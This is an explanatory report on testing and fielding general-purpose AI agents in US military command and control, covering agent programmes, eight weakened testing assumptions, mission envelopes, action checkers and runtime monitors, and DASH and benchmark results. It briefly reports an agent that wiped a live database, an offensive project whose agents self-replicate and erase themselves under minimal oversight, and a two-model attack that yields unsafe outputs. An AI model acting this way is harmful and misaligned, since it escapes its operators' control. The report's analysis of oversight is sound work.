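# Moving general-purpose AI agents from the laboratory to the battlefield: testing, fielding and risks

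## What is being moved from the laboratory to the theatre

A general-purpose AI agent is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini) joined to software that gives it tools, a memory and a control loop, so it can pursue a goal over many steps. Technology companies developed agents mainly for programming and office work. Since late 2025, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has been bringing them onto military networks, where they summarise reports, look for intruders and, in newer projects, prepare options for commanders.

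Some of that work extends to forward theatres, which are areas of current or imminent military operations where an enemy can reach the equipment, networks and people. Whoever approves an agent for use there must first judge whether the results of tests run elsewhere will still hold. Armies have long experience of making that judgement about rifles and radios but very little with agents, partly because agents are harder to define.

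### The model, the agent and the deployed system

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels, each nested in the next. The model interprets, reasons and selects the next action. The agent is the model plus the software around it: memory, tools and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. The deployed system is one or more agents, their users and the organisation those users work in.

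An invented example shows how the levels fit together. The staff officers of a brigade, an army formation of a few thousand soldiers, use a planning agent to help turn the commander's objective into courses of action, the proposed plans from which the commander picks one. An officer types in the objective. The software sends it to the model with a list of available tools and any notes from earlier sessions. The model returns text containing a request, say to search the last day's intelligence reports for the state of the bridges in a valley. The software runs the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop may repeat eighty times, with calls to a map service, a fuel calculator and a database of unit strengths, before the model writes out three courses of action. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and actions, including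 the final plans. The deployed system also includes the officers who read the plans, the time they have to read them, and the commander who chooses one.

Each level can fail while the others work. The model may misread a report, the software may give it last week's unit strengths, or a tired staff may pass on a plan that nobody has read closely. Richard and colleagues add that some behaviour appears only when the parts are combined, and that testers then struggle to trace it to any one part. A good score for the model is therefore weak evidence of how well the brigade will perform.

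Militaries have used AI for years, but mostly systems narrower than general-purpose agents. The Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir that merges many data feeds into one display, includes computer-vision models that detect and categorise possible targets (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. A tester can gather a few thousand labelled pictures, count the mistakes and report an error rate that should hold for similar pictures. Snow or a new camera may change the error rate, but the classifier's inputs and possible outputs are still clearly defined.

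With an agent, neither list is closed. Richard and colleagues name seven properties that cause the trouble:

- The agent keeps a memory between sessions and between shifts of operators, so the agent that testers examined in March differs from the one in use in May.
- It may reorder its priorities when circumstances change, without an instruction to do so.
- The set of databases and tools within its reach can grow after approval.
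- Nobody can list all its possible actions in advance.
- It selects which sources to query, and so shapes the information it works from.
- Small differences build up along a trajectory, because each step feeds the next. The same starting point can end in quite different plans.
- It can hand parts of a task to further agents in ordinary language, which is harder to check automatically than a fixed data format.

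They treat agency as a matter of degree, and many products with "agent" in the name have only two or three of these properties. They infer their conclusions from how agents and test methods work. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but did not test any agents.

### How a forward theatre differs from a laboratory or an office

Laboratory tasks usually come with well-organized files and a known correct answer. Reports from a theatre arrive late, contradict each other and leave gaps, and some contain false information that an enemy has planted.

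The networks also differ. In a laboratory, the agent reaches a data centre over a fast, steady link, and the developer can watch its behaviour and correct it. Many classified military networks are "air-gapped", meaning they are not connected to the public internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that Google employees have objected that the company cannot monitor its AI on such networks. Closer to the fighting, distance, terrain, damage or jamming may disrupt even the military's own link.

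Tempo matters mostly because it limits the time people have to check an agent's output. If the hardware allows, an agent can work as fast in a theatre as in an office, but the officer who should check its output may have only minutes to do what an office worker has an afternoon for.

On the battlefield, an enemy can plant documents, fake sensor readings or attack the agent directly, whereas a benchmark contains difficulties that its designers thought of and does not change in response to the agent. An Army official raised the risk of attacks on the service's planned cyber-defence agents in Lawrence (2026), *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

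An agent's mistakes can do more serious harm in battle than in an office. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) includes a warning from Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, about a company whose agent wiped a live database. A good backup may restore the data, but the harm from a plan that sends a convoy over a mined bridge can't be undone.

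In most of these respects, a military office at home is much closer to the laboratory than to the theatre. Its staff may wear uniform and handle sensitive files, but they have reliable power and can correct a wrong memo.

### Command and control, and the tests that precede fielding

These agents mostly serve command and control, the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Richard and colleagues write that command sets the intent and starting conditions, which control then adjusts as events unfold. They also describe any arrangement for command and control by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An agent can change all three without anyone ordering a reorganisation. If the hypothetical planning agent searches one intelligence database and skips another, it has determined part of what the commander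 will know, even though its assigned task is only to draft plans.

Militaries test equipment in two broad ways. Developmental testing checks a system against its specification under controlled conditions, while engineers are still building and repairing it. For the planning agent, a developmental test might check whether it returns a plan within ten minutes and cites only documents that exist. In operational testing, the kind of people who will use the system try it under conditions meant to resemble real use, including an opposing force, to find out whether the unit can do its job with it. An agent could meet its full specification and still fail an operational test, for instance because the staff cannot follow its reasoning at three in the morning while the opposing force jams the radios.

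Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and both from the decision to field a system. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes that decision, weighing the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may have good reasons, such as urgent need, to field an agent with mediocre results, but those reasons do not improve the results.

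### Office use: GenAI.mil

Most of the public numbers about agents in the US military concern office work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the models are cleared for impact level 5, the Pentagon's tier for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the ChatGPT version supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

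Use has grown quickly, but officials' figures conflict. In late September 2026, a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). The same week, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) attributed the figure in its title to a top official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so either the officials counted different things or one number was out of date. The half-million figure is more useful because it measures regular use. It also casts doubt on the 1.5 million "daily users" that Constantin gave for June.

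Since March 2026 the portal has also let people build agents with Agent Designer, a tool that needs no programming. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes custom assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, draw on several data sources and can be passed between colleagues. Its examples are after-action reports, memos and financial analysis. Within five weeks personnel had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions with them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

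That is about eleven sessions per agent. Presumably many were experiments or small tools for one person's paperwork, and few had all seven of the properties above. But each is a separate configuration with its own instructions and data. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. The department has more agents than it can examine one by one, even without an enemy.

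### Classified networks and headquarters

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to bring commercial AI onto classified networks at impact levels 6 and 7. Financial Express listed the companies as OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX and Reflection AI, with Oracle added later. Anthropic was absent after a dispute over terms of use. The stated purposes were to combine data, improve understanding of the situation and support decisions in complex operations. Officials gave little detail about specific tasks.

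An agreement of this kind permits use but is not evidence of it. Harper reported that in late September James Mazol, deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, was still speaking in the future tense about spreading frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks. But general-purpose models had already reached some classified work through Maven, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use that platform.

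The fullest public account of wartime use comes from US Transportation Command, the headquarters that moves troops and cargo around the world. When the Iran campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026, the command seated data scientists beside the operators in its operations centre. Ryan Samuelson, its chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks, under orders to deliver a first working version of each within 24 hours. One tool picked out incoming State Department cables likely to affect the command, such as those about restrictions on bases and overflight. Another summarised the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours.

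Some of the 33 apps were dashboards, not agents. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the team also used a Palantir product that coordinates AI agents inside Maven, and relays Samuelson's estimate that about half the tools remain in use. The outlet looked for a second independent report of the 33 apps and found none. Samuelson's figures measure speed, not how often a summary left out a cable that mattered. A tool due in 24 hours can hardly have gone through an operational test first, so in effect the operators tested it during the war.

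Agent Network is intended for use closer to combat. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026. Its partners are US Pacific Command, US Southern Command and US European Command, and its contractors are Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk reported that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the longer-term aim is a common network of agents to replace the tools that each unit builds for itself.

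It is hard to tell how far the project has got. In the June release, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". The Department of War's website describes the purpose more modestly, as "agent development and experimentation". The work it covers ranges from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). In August, *Agent Network* (2026), from the trade group Potomac Officers Club, still mostly described what the agents would do. None of these accounts gives a number of users or a test result.

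The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. That may well be true of the final choice, but an agent that scans the feeds and turns some findings into options still influences which choices reach the commander. The department has also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and Richard and colleagues take that promise as their starting point. They doubt that established methods, even when faithfully applied, can yet support broad claims about how such a system will behave once fielded.

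### Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command has given the clearest public description of agents moving in stages from a test environment to a live network. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, which began with nearly a dozen people, to build agents for a handful of jobs such as data engineer. By October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that these agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, and then, over time, on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network.

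Human operators check the agents' work daily and retrain them where needed. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, told a conference in October that all of the work still had a human in the loop and that the command would give the agents more freedom as they proved reliable. He also said that so far no agent had strayed. That is a commander's assurance about his own programme, but an outsider could at least check the procedure he describes.

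This case is also hard to classify as office or theatre use, because the agents run on computers far from any battlefield but work on a network that real adversaries attack.

Two related projects are less advanced. Project Griffin aims at agents that detect and counter intrusions on their own. It reached a pilot in October, worth a combined $2.6 million to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The other project, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is mainly offensive. Its agents would enter an enemy network, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. According to the project's own page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", which is close to the opposite of Eubank's daily checks. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports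 that it is not publicly known whether a working tool exists.

### Allies, and use near the front

The movement extends beyond the United States. NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), so allied headquarters have the type of platform on which Transportation Command built its tools. This does not establish that NATO runs agents on it. Richard and colleagues write only that several militaries are, or may soon be, developing capabilities comparable to Agent Network.

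Below the large headquarters, the public evidence concerns access and preparation more than use. A licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets Marines at any echelon obtain Maven accounts. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that some 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month that summer, and that the Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. This does not show that Marines are using agents in the theatre, because having an account does not mean using an agent, and situation reports can be filed from a barracks in the United States.

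The Army is fielding Next Generation Command and Control, a shared software base for sensors, weapons and applications. It has reached soldiers of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions and is now going to I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific. I Corps will have to link sites thousands of miles apart, some of them under threat of jamming. Nine companies are sharing $93.6 million to write applications for the system, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). The article does not mention agents, but software like this is a likely way for them to reach a division or brigade.

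The closest thing to a public example at unit level comes from the 101st Airborne Division, based at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Working in a tent there, a Pentagon team led by Capt. Ryan Hetrick built an agent with the division's soldiers and cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Hetrick's figure, like Samuelson's, measures time saved but not accuracy.

Public sources do not show general-purpose agents in use by a brigade, battalion or company in a forward theatre. They also do not show what hardware such a unit would run an agent on, what happens when its link drops, or how often its soldiers catch a mistake. Classified or unreported use may exist. The hypothetical brigade planning agent would go a step beyond every case described here.

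## Defining the agent's job and what would count as acceptable

Before anyone tests an agent for a forward theatre, someone has to specify what it may do, where, with which tools, and the criteria for accepting it. Public descriptions of military agents rarely include this much detail. The Department of War promises that testing will ensure Agent Network "strengthens mission performance", but testers can do little with that promise until someone specifies the mission and how to measure performance. The promise of options within seconds is easier to test because testers can time the agent, but speed alone doesn't make an agent fit to field.

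Suppose the brigade gives its hypothetical planning agent a narrower job than drafting whole courses of action. The agent reads reports from the brigade's units and, about 200 times a day, proposes moving units or sending them supplies. It may query other systems but may not issue orders. This description leaves many questions open, including whether the agent may propose moving an ally's unit, what should happen when reports stop arriving, and how many bad proposals are too many.

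### What the official test rules cover

The Pentagon's own rules give limited help. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, but it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, the class that includes large language models, and leaves that class to an update once test procedures mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves generative AI to later editions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer guidebook on testing AI among its entries up to April 2026.

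Teams do have some guidance. Two days after the manual took effect, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), announced a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI.

The central requirement of the Department of Defense manual is that testers define the operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for how the system performs across all of that space. This requirement would suit agents well, although it does not bind anyone who tests them.

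### The assurance case

An assurance case has much the same parts: claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence relevant to those claims, and an argument that the evidence supports them. Richard and colleagues worry most about the argument, because a test programme can produce many claims and plenty of evidence without examining whether the evidence supports the claims.

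One claim about the invented brigade agent might be that fewer than 1 in 100 of its proposals rest on a fact, such as a unit's position or fuel stock, that the brigade's own reports contradict. Testers give the agent reports from past exercises, check 300 of its proposals and find no such error. If the true error rate were 1%, they would see no errors in 300 proposals only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the result looks like good support for the claim.

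But the calculation treats each proposal as an independent draw from one stable process, and it covers only proposals made in the test. To carry the result over to the theatre, the testers must argue four further things:

- The agent in the theatre has the same configuration as the one they tested.
- Exercise reports resemble wartime reports.
- The 300 cases cover the kinds of decision the brigade will face.
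- Contradicted facts are the errors that matter.

The equivalent arguments are fairly easy to make for a truck. A truck that climbs a slope on the test range will climb a similar slope elsewhere, and a mechanic can confirm that it hasn't changed. A fielded agent that has a memory and can choose its sources may differ from the tested one on all four counts. Its testers could follow every required procedure and still have poor evidence of how it will behave in the field.

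### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

To identify the assumptions behind established tests, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly directives, frameworks and reports from military organisations. They arrived at the 240 practices by counting each distinct testing activity that a document described in enough detail to show what it examines, at which stage and against what criterion. They then looked for each method's assumptions about the system under test, and kept only those that the description stated or directly implied. A dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, with personal contacts in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, helped qualify the findings.

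They ended up with eight assumptions. The illustrations here follow the study's own hypothetical scenarios.

1. Testers can sort the system's behaviour into groups and let one sample stand for each group. An agent makes two proposals to reassign units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one from the group may never look at the dangerous one.

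2. Testers know in advance what inputs the system will receive. An agent that tracks ships for a naval task group selects which radars and acoustic sensors to query. If testers jam one radar, the agent may turn to others, so the jamming alters both the agent's inputs and its results. The testers then struggle to say what caused a worse picture.

3. The list of connected systems and tools is settled before fielding. A new ally joins a coalition network and connects its own agent, with its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. From that moment the approved list is out of date.

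4. Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Judging the agent therefore requires a measure of how widely its plans vary, as well as a judgement of each plan.

5. Test results stay valid until someone declares a change. A naval officer coming on watch inherits the agent's picture of the sea, which mixes real sightings with the agent's inferences from earlier watches and does not label which is which. Those stored inferences affect what the agent does next. Nobody has changed the software version, so nothing prompts a retest.

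6. The objective stays fixed from the design of the test to the end of the mission. An agent that coordinates several levels of command reorders their priorities. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and from outside the two look the same.

7. Parts that work separately will work together in predictable ways. Three agents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance for one operation. Each plan is sound, but they assume different unit positions and timetables, and the conflict appears only when another agent merges them.

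8. A human operator can step in to prevent unacceptable behaviour. An agent reallocates units continuously, so its speed determines how much each officer has to check. In the busiest hours, officers have the least time to stop a bad proposal.

Some experimental evidence counts against the assumption about combining parts, though it doesn't come from a military system. Richard and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone.

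Agents are impossible to test exhaustively, but so are older systems such as a fighter jet's software. Established methods can cope with an enormous range of behaviour as long as testers can divide it up sensibly, which is harder to do with agents.

A brigade could also make some of the assumptions hold again by accepting a less useful agent. If it wiped the agent's memory every night and refused all new connections, test results would stay current for longer and the list of tools would stay fixed. This would not work for the naval agent in the study, because its job is to carry information about the situation from one watch to the next. An agent that proposes fuel deliveries from the day's reports may lose little usefulness.

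The study relies on public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Formal documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do. Most of the literature predates military agents, and the study included no tests of its own. The eight assumptions are therefore best used as questions to ask about a test plan. The study does not show that any particular agent's tests are worthless, or which assumption causes the most trouble in practice.

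Richard and colleagues doubt broad claims but think narrower ones may be recoverable if the methods behind them mature. One way to narrow a claim is to limit the agent's job.

### The mission envelope

A mission envelope is the set of roles, places, conditions and actions for which an agent is approved. The idea is familiar from physical equipment such as aircraft. In the Department of Defense guidebook's example, an aircraft's envelope might consist of an altitude range, a range of cruising speeds and the permissible weather. Inside those limits performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where the exceptions lie. They know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound, and from human-factors research that two-way voice communication degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

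Machine learning usually has no theory of that kind. Small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and the guidebook warns that unacceptable performance may be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of concentrated at the edges. An agent's envelope therefore marks the region that the testers' claims cover and from which they must draw their cases, but they cannot know that the agent works everywhere inside it.

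Developers of self-driving cars have faced a similar problem. They declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car's automated features are meant to function, and list the behaviours the car must show there. They then draw test scenarios from the domain and report how much of it they have covered. For example, four kinds of weather, five classes of road and six speed bands give 120 combinations to test. Testing all 120 does not prove that the car is safe in each, since every combination contains endless variations, but it gives the developer a definite way to measure coverage. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this approach to command and control.

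They also expect the transfer to be difficult, because a theatre is contested and its conditions are harder to list than weather and roads. An enemy who learns that an agent performs poorly when reports are late can try to delay them, whereas rain does not respond to a car's weaknesses. A car can also detect rain, but a brigade staff often cannot tell whether a report is genuine. If the envelope excluded enemy deception, the staff would often not know when the agent had left it.

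A partial answer is to write the conditions in terms that the staff or the software can check, such as the age of reports and the state of the network. A first draft for the invented brigade agent might read:

- The agent proposes moves and supplies for the brigade's own 30 companies. It does not propose attacks or targets, and it does not plan for allied or neighbouring units.
- It runs at the brigade's main headquarters and covers only the brigade's assigned area.
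- It may query four systems: the unit reports, the supply ledger, the map service and the log of road and bridge conditions. Connecting a fifth requires a new approval.
- It makes proposals only while all four systems are reachable and at least 25 of the 30 companies have reported within the past six hours.
- It makes about 200 proposals a day, and the staff pause it if the total passes 250.
- An officer accepts or rejects every proposal, and only officers issue orders.

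Someone would have to justify each number in this draft. Under the reporting rule, a battle that stopped six companies from reporting would shut the agent off, perhaps just when the staff most wanted help. Lowering the requirement to 15 companies would keep it running, but the testers would have to show that its proposals remain sound when half the brigade is not reporting. A wider envelope always requires more testing. A very narrow one may leave an agent that can be used only when there is little fighting, and the staff would need to keep practising the job by hand.

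The envelope also leaves deception unsolved. Forged reports that arrive on time would satisfy every condition in the list.

### Rules that software checks before an action

Some limits need not depend on the model's behaviour. A separate checker can sit between the model and the software that carries out its actions, compare each requested action with a set of written rules, and block any that breaks a rule, however persuasive the model's stated justification. Richard and colleagues call such rules executable constraints.

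The invented brigade agent has three prohibitions:

1. It must never send an order or change a record in any system except its own list of proposals.
2. It must never propose moving a company that the commander has locked in place.
3. It must never propose a route over a road or bridge that the condition log marks as closed or mined.

The ban on sending orders is the easiest to enforce. The brigade gives the agent read-only accounts and no connection to the system that carries orders, so the agent cannot issue one directly, even if its output is badly wrong. For locked companies, the checker compares each proposed move with a list that the commander's staff maintain. The route rule takes a little more work because the checker has to break each route into segments and look up each one.

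Richard and colleagues describe several ways to build such checks. Constraint languages let testers write precise rules, such as which kinds of action need permission first. In a two-stage design, engineers formally verify a policy before deployment, and the software then only has to check each proposed action against it. Behavioural contracts are weaker because they require an agent to comply only with at least a stated probability. At 200 proposals a day, a 99.9% contract would still allow the brigade one violation every five days on average. That might be tolerable for a rule about formatting but not for one about routes through minefields. Researchers have tried some of these methods on commercial agent software, though only in a narrow range of conditions, and nobody has publicly validated them for command and control.

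Even a perfect checker can enforce only what someone has written as a rule. Suppose the commander locks a company in place because it protects the flank of the main attack. The agent could obey the rule and still propose sending that company's fuel to another unit, leaving it unable to respond when the attack begins. The commander wanted the flank protected, but whether it is protected depends on the enemy, the ground and the timing, which a simple comparison cannot test. Richard and colleagues point out that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property an engineer would have to prove, and they recommend methods of proof for the limits of the envelope.

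Rules also inherit errors in their data. If the log lists a mined bridge as open, the checker will pass the route.

A related design is runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a machine-learning model and switches to a simpler, more dependable method when the model seems unreliable. For the brigade, the simpler method might be a fixed rule that requests fuel whenever a company falls below a third of its stock, or a logistics officer working by hand. The Department of Defense guidebook describes clear benefits but warns that this design requires more testing. Testers must check that the monitor detects quickly enough when the model is unreliable, that the switch works in both directions and that the fallback can do the job. If the fallback is a person, they must also consider fatigue and response time. The whole system must also run on the power and cooling available.

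### Choosing what to measure

The brigade also needs measurable claims to show that the agent does something useful, because envelopes and prohibitions only limit what it does. A poorly chosen measure can make an agent worse.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical detector of chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the detection of real attacks, the developers will train the model to miss as few attacks as possible, with little regard for false alarms. False alarms may then become so frequent that soldiers cannot use the detector. The guidebook calls such a mismatch between a model's specification and the mission a common failure.

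The claim about contradicted facts has the opposite weakness. An agent could meet it by making very few proposals, all of them obvious. The invented brigade agent therefore has two claims, which pull against each other:

- Fewer than 1 in 100 proposals rest on a fact that the brigade's own reports contradict.
- At least 95 in 100 urgent requests for supplies lead to a workable proposal within 15 minutes.

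At 200 proposals a day, the limit on contradicted facts allows an average of just under two proposals that contain them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the errors, since a miscounted crate of rations counts the same under the claim as a company placed on the wrong side of a river. The guidebook notes that machine-learning models can occasionally produce wildly wrong outputs, and that developers can sometimes accept a higher average error in return for fewer extreme ones. A brigade might reasonably prefer that, but the safer agent would look worse if judged by its error rate alone.

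Both claims also concern the agent's output, but the brigade cares about whether its companies run out of fuel. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and considers it good practice to revise the measures during development. An operational test could compare how often companies run short with and without the agent. If both claims held but the shortages continued, the brigade would have chosen the wrong claims.

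According to the guidebook, developers usually can't set the thresholds themselves because they don't know which errors are acceptable in a mission. The authority that decides on fielding should set the thresholds, preferably before anyone sees a test score. Otherwise there will be pressure to accept whatever score the agent achieved.

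## Reading laboratory results on performance

Once the fielding authority has set its thresholds, it can look at test scores. A score describes one set of trials. Whether it supports a claim about the theatre depends on the task, the comparison, the judges and the number of separate trials. The best-known public scores for AI in military planning come from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH.

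### The DASH experiments

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each sprint, software teams build AI tools for one part of battle management (directing forces during a fight), and military operators try them on simulated problems. The published accounts do not say how closely the tools resembled general-purpose agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

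DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, covered the choice of a weapon for a given target. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do the job unaided and then built tools to help them, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the team that ran the experiment said that the tools generated 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the tools were about 400 times as fast per plan.

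Accounts of the tools' quality seem to conflict. Henley's official article, which the U.S. Air Force published on 19 September 2025, put their accuracy "on par with human performance". Days later the general told reporters that some of the plans were not fully viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky was cloudy.

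Both accounts can be true. If people also make many mistakes, a tool can match them and still produce many bad plans, and Henley gives no error rate for the people in DASH-2. The official article also says that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least one tool was wrong about three times in ten. The 90% is an estimate of the repair's effect. To confirm it, the team would have to test the repaired tool on new problems, because a repair designed around known mistakes will do well on those mistakes.

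"Hallucination" usually means an invented fact, but the general's example is a relevant fact left out. Omissions can be harder to catch because every sentence in the plan may be true, and the officer reading it has to think of the clouds without being prompted. The number of plans makes omissions even harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be bad, and one person spending a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. In practice, officers would look at only a few, so a test should score the ones they see.

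The general blamed the errors partly on the two-week development time. That is plausible, and it would be unfair to assume that such tools can do no better than a two-week prototype. But DASH-2 does not show that more time would have removed the errors.

DASH-3, held that autumn, moved on to fuller courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while AI systems could produce plans in under one minute. The organisers observed no hallucinations.

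The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately gave mostly Air Force operators unfamiliar problems from several domains, under time pressure and with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The 48% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well an experienced staff does its normal job. The tools had not seen the problems before either, but the company behind the best one had converted the whole briefing, probably about 20 pages, into a form its software could process, which a brigade in battle cannot expect a vendor to do with each night's reports.

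Reporting the best of several tools also inflates the score. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each produces a valid plan 85% of the time, and judges grade 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the top score will be about 93% on average. The public accounts of DASH-3 omit the number of plans graded and the other tools' scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 97% was luck. A buyer could find out by testing the winner again on new problems.

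DASH-3 also does not show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud cover. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced effects such as airfield closures. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The two experiments support the narrower conclusion that AI tools can turn well-prepared data into many plans within seconds, and that at least one tool's plans were mostly workable. A commander short of time may find such plans valuable, especially if improving a rough plan takes an officer less time than writing one. One participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions".

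A brigade would learn most from comparing how its own staff perform with and without the agent. A later sprint came closer to this by measuring crews' runs with and without vendors' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for either condition.

### Military benchmarks and vendors' scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that testers can compare systems or repeat a test later. Few benchmarks cover military work. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 8,208 studies of language-model benchmarks in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2% concerned defence. Most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS wants a shared collection of military benchmarks, realistic test environments and "uplift" studies,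 which compare the same task with and without AI.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), one of the most detailed military benchmarks so far, tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. The best model met 62% of the requirements.

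The pattern of failures is more useful than the ranking. Across models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those the model had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief said only "willing regional partners". A reader would see nothing wrong with that phrase, but a planner could not use it to arrange overflight rights. The models were especially weak at identifying what information the commander would need next, meeting only 31% of the requirements for that task.

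The benchmark has no human baseline, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so a score of 62% might be better or worse than a typical staff's. One model's content filter cut off nine briefs, including every brief the model attempted on one crisis, so a military buyer should also check whether a commercial model will do the work at all.

An earlier benchmark, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from wars since 1945 and scored both their tactics and their compliance with the laws of war. Tactical quality fell sharply in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger. Small models suited to field hardware broke legal limits at rates approaching 70%, while the leading closed models mostly complied. Because the scenarios are historical, a model may have memorised what happened. Li and colleagues screened for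 this, but they could run their statistical check only on open models.

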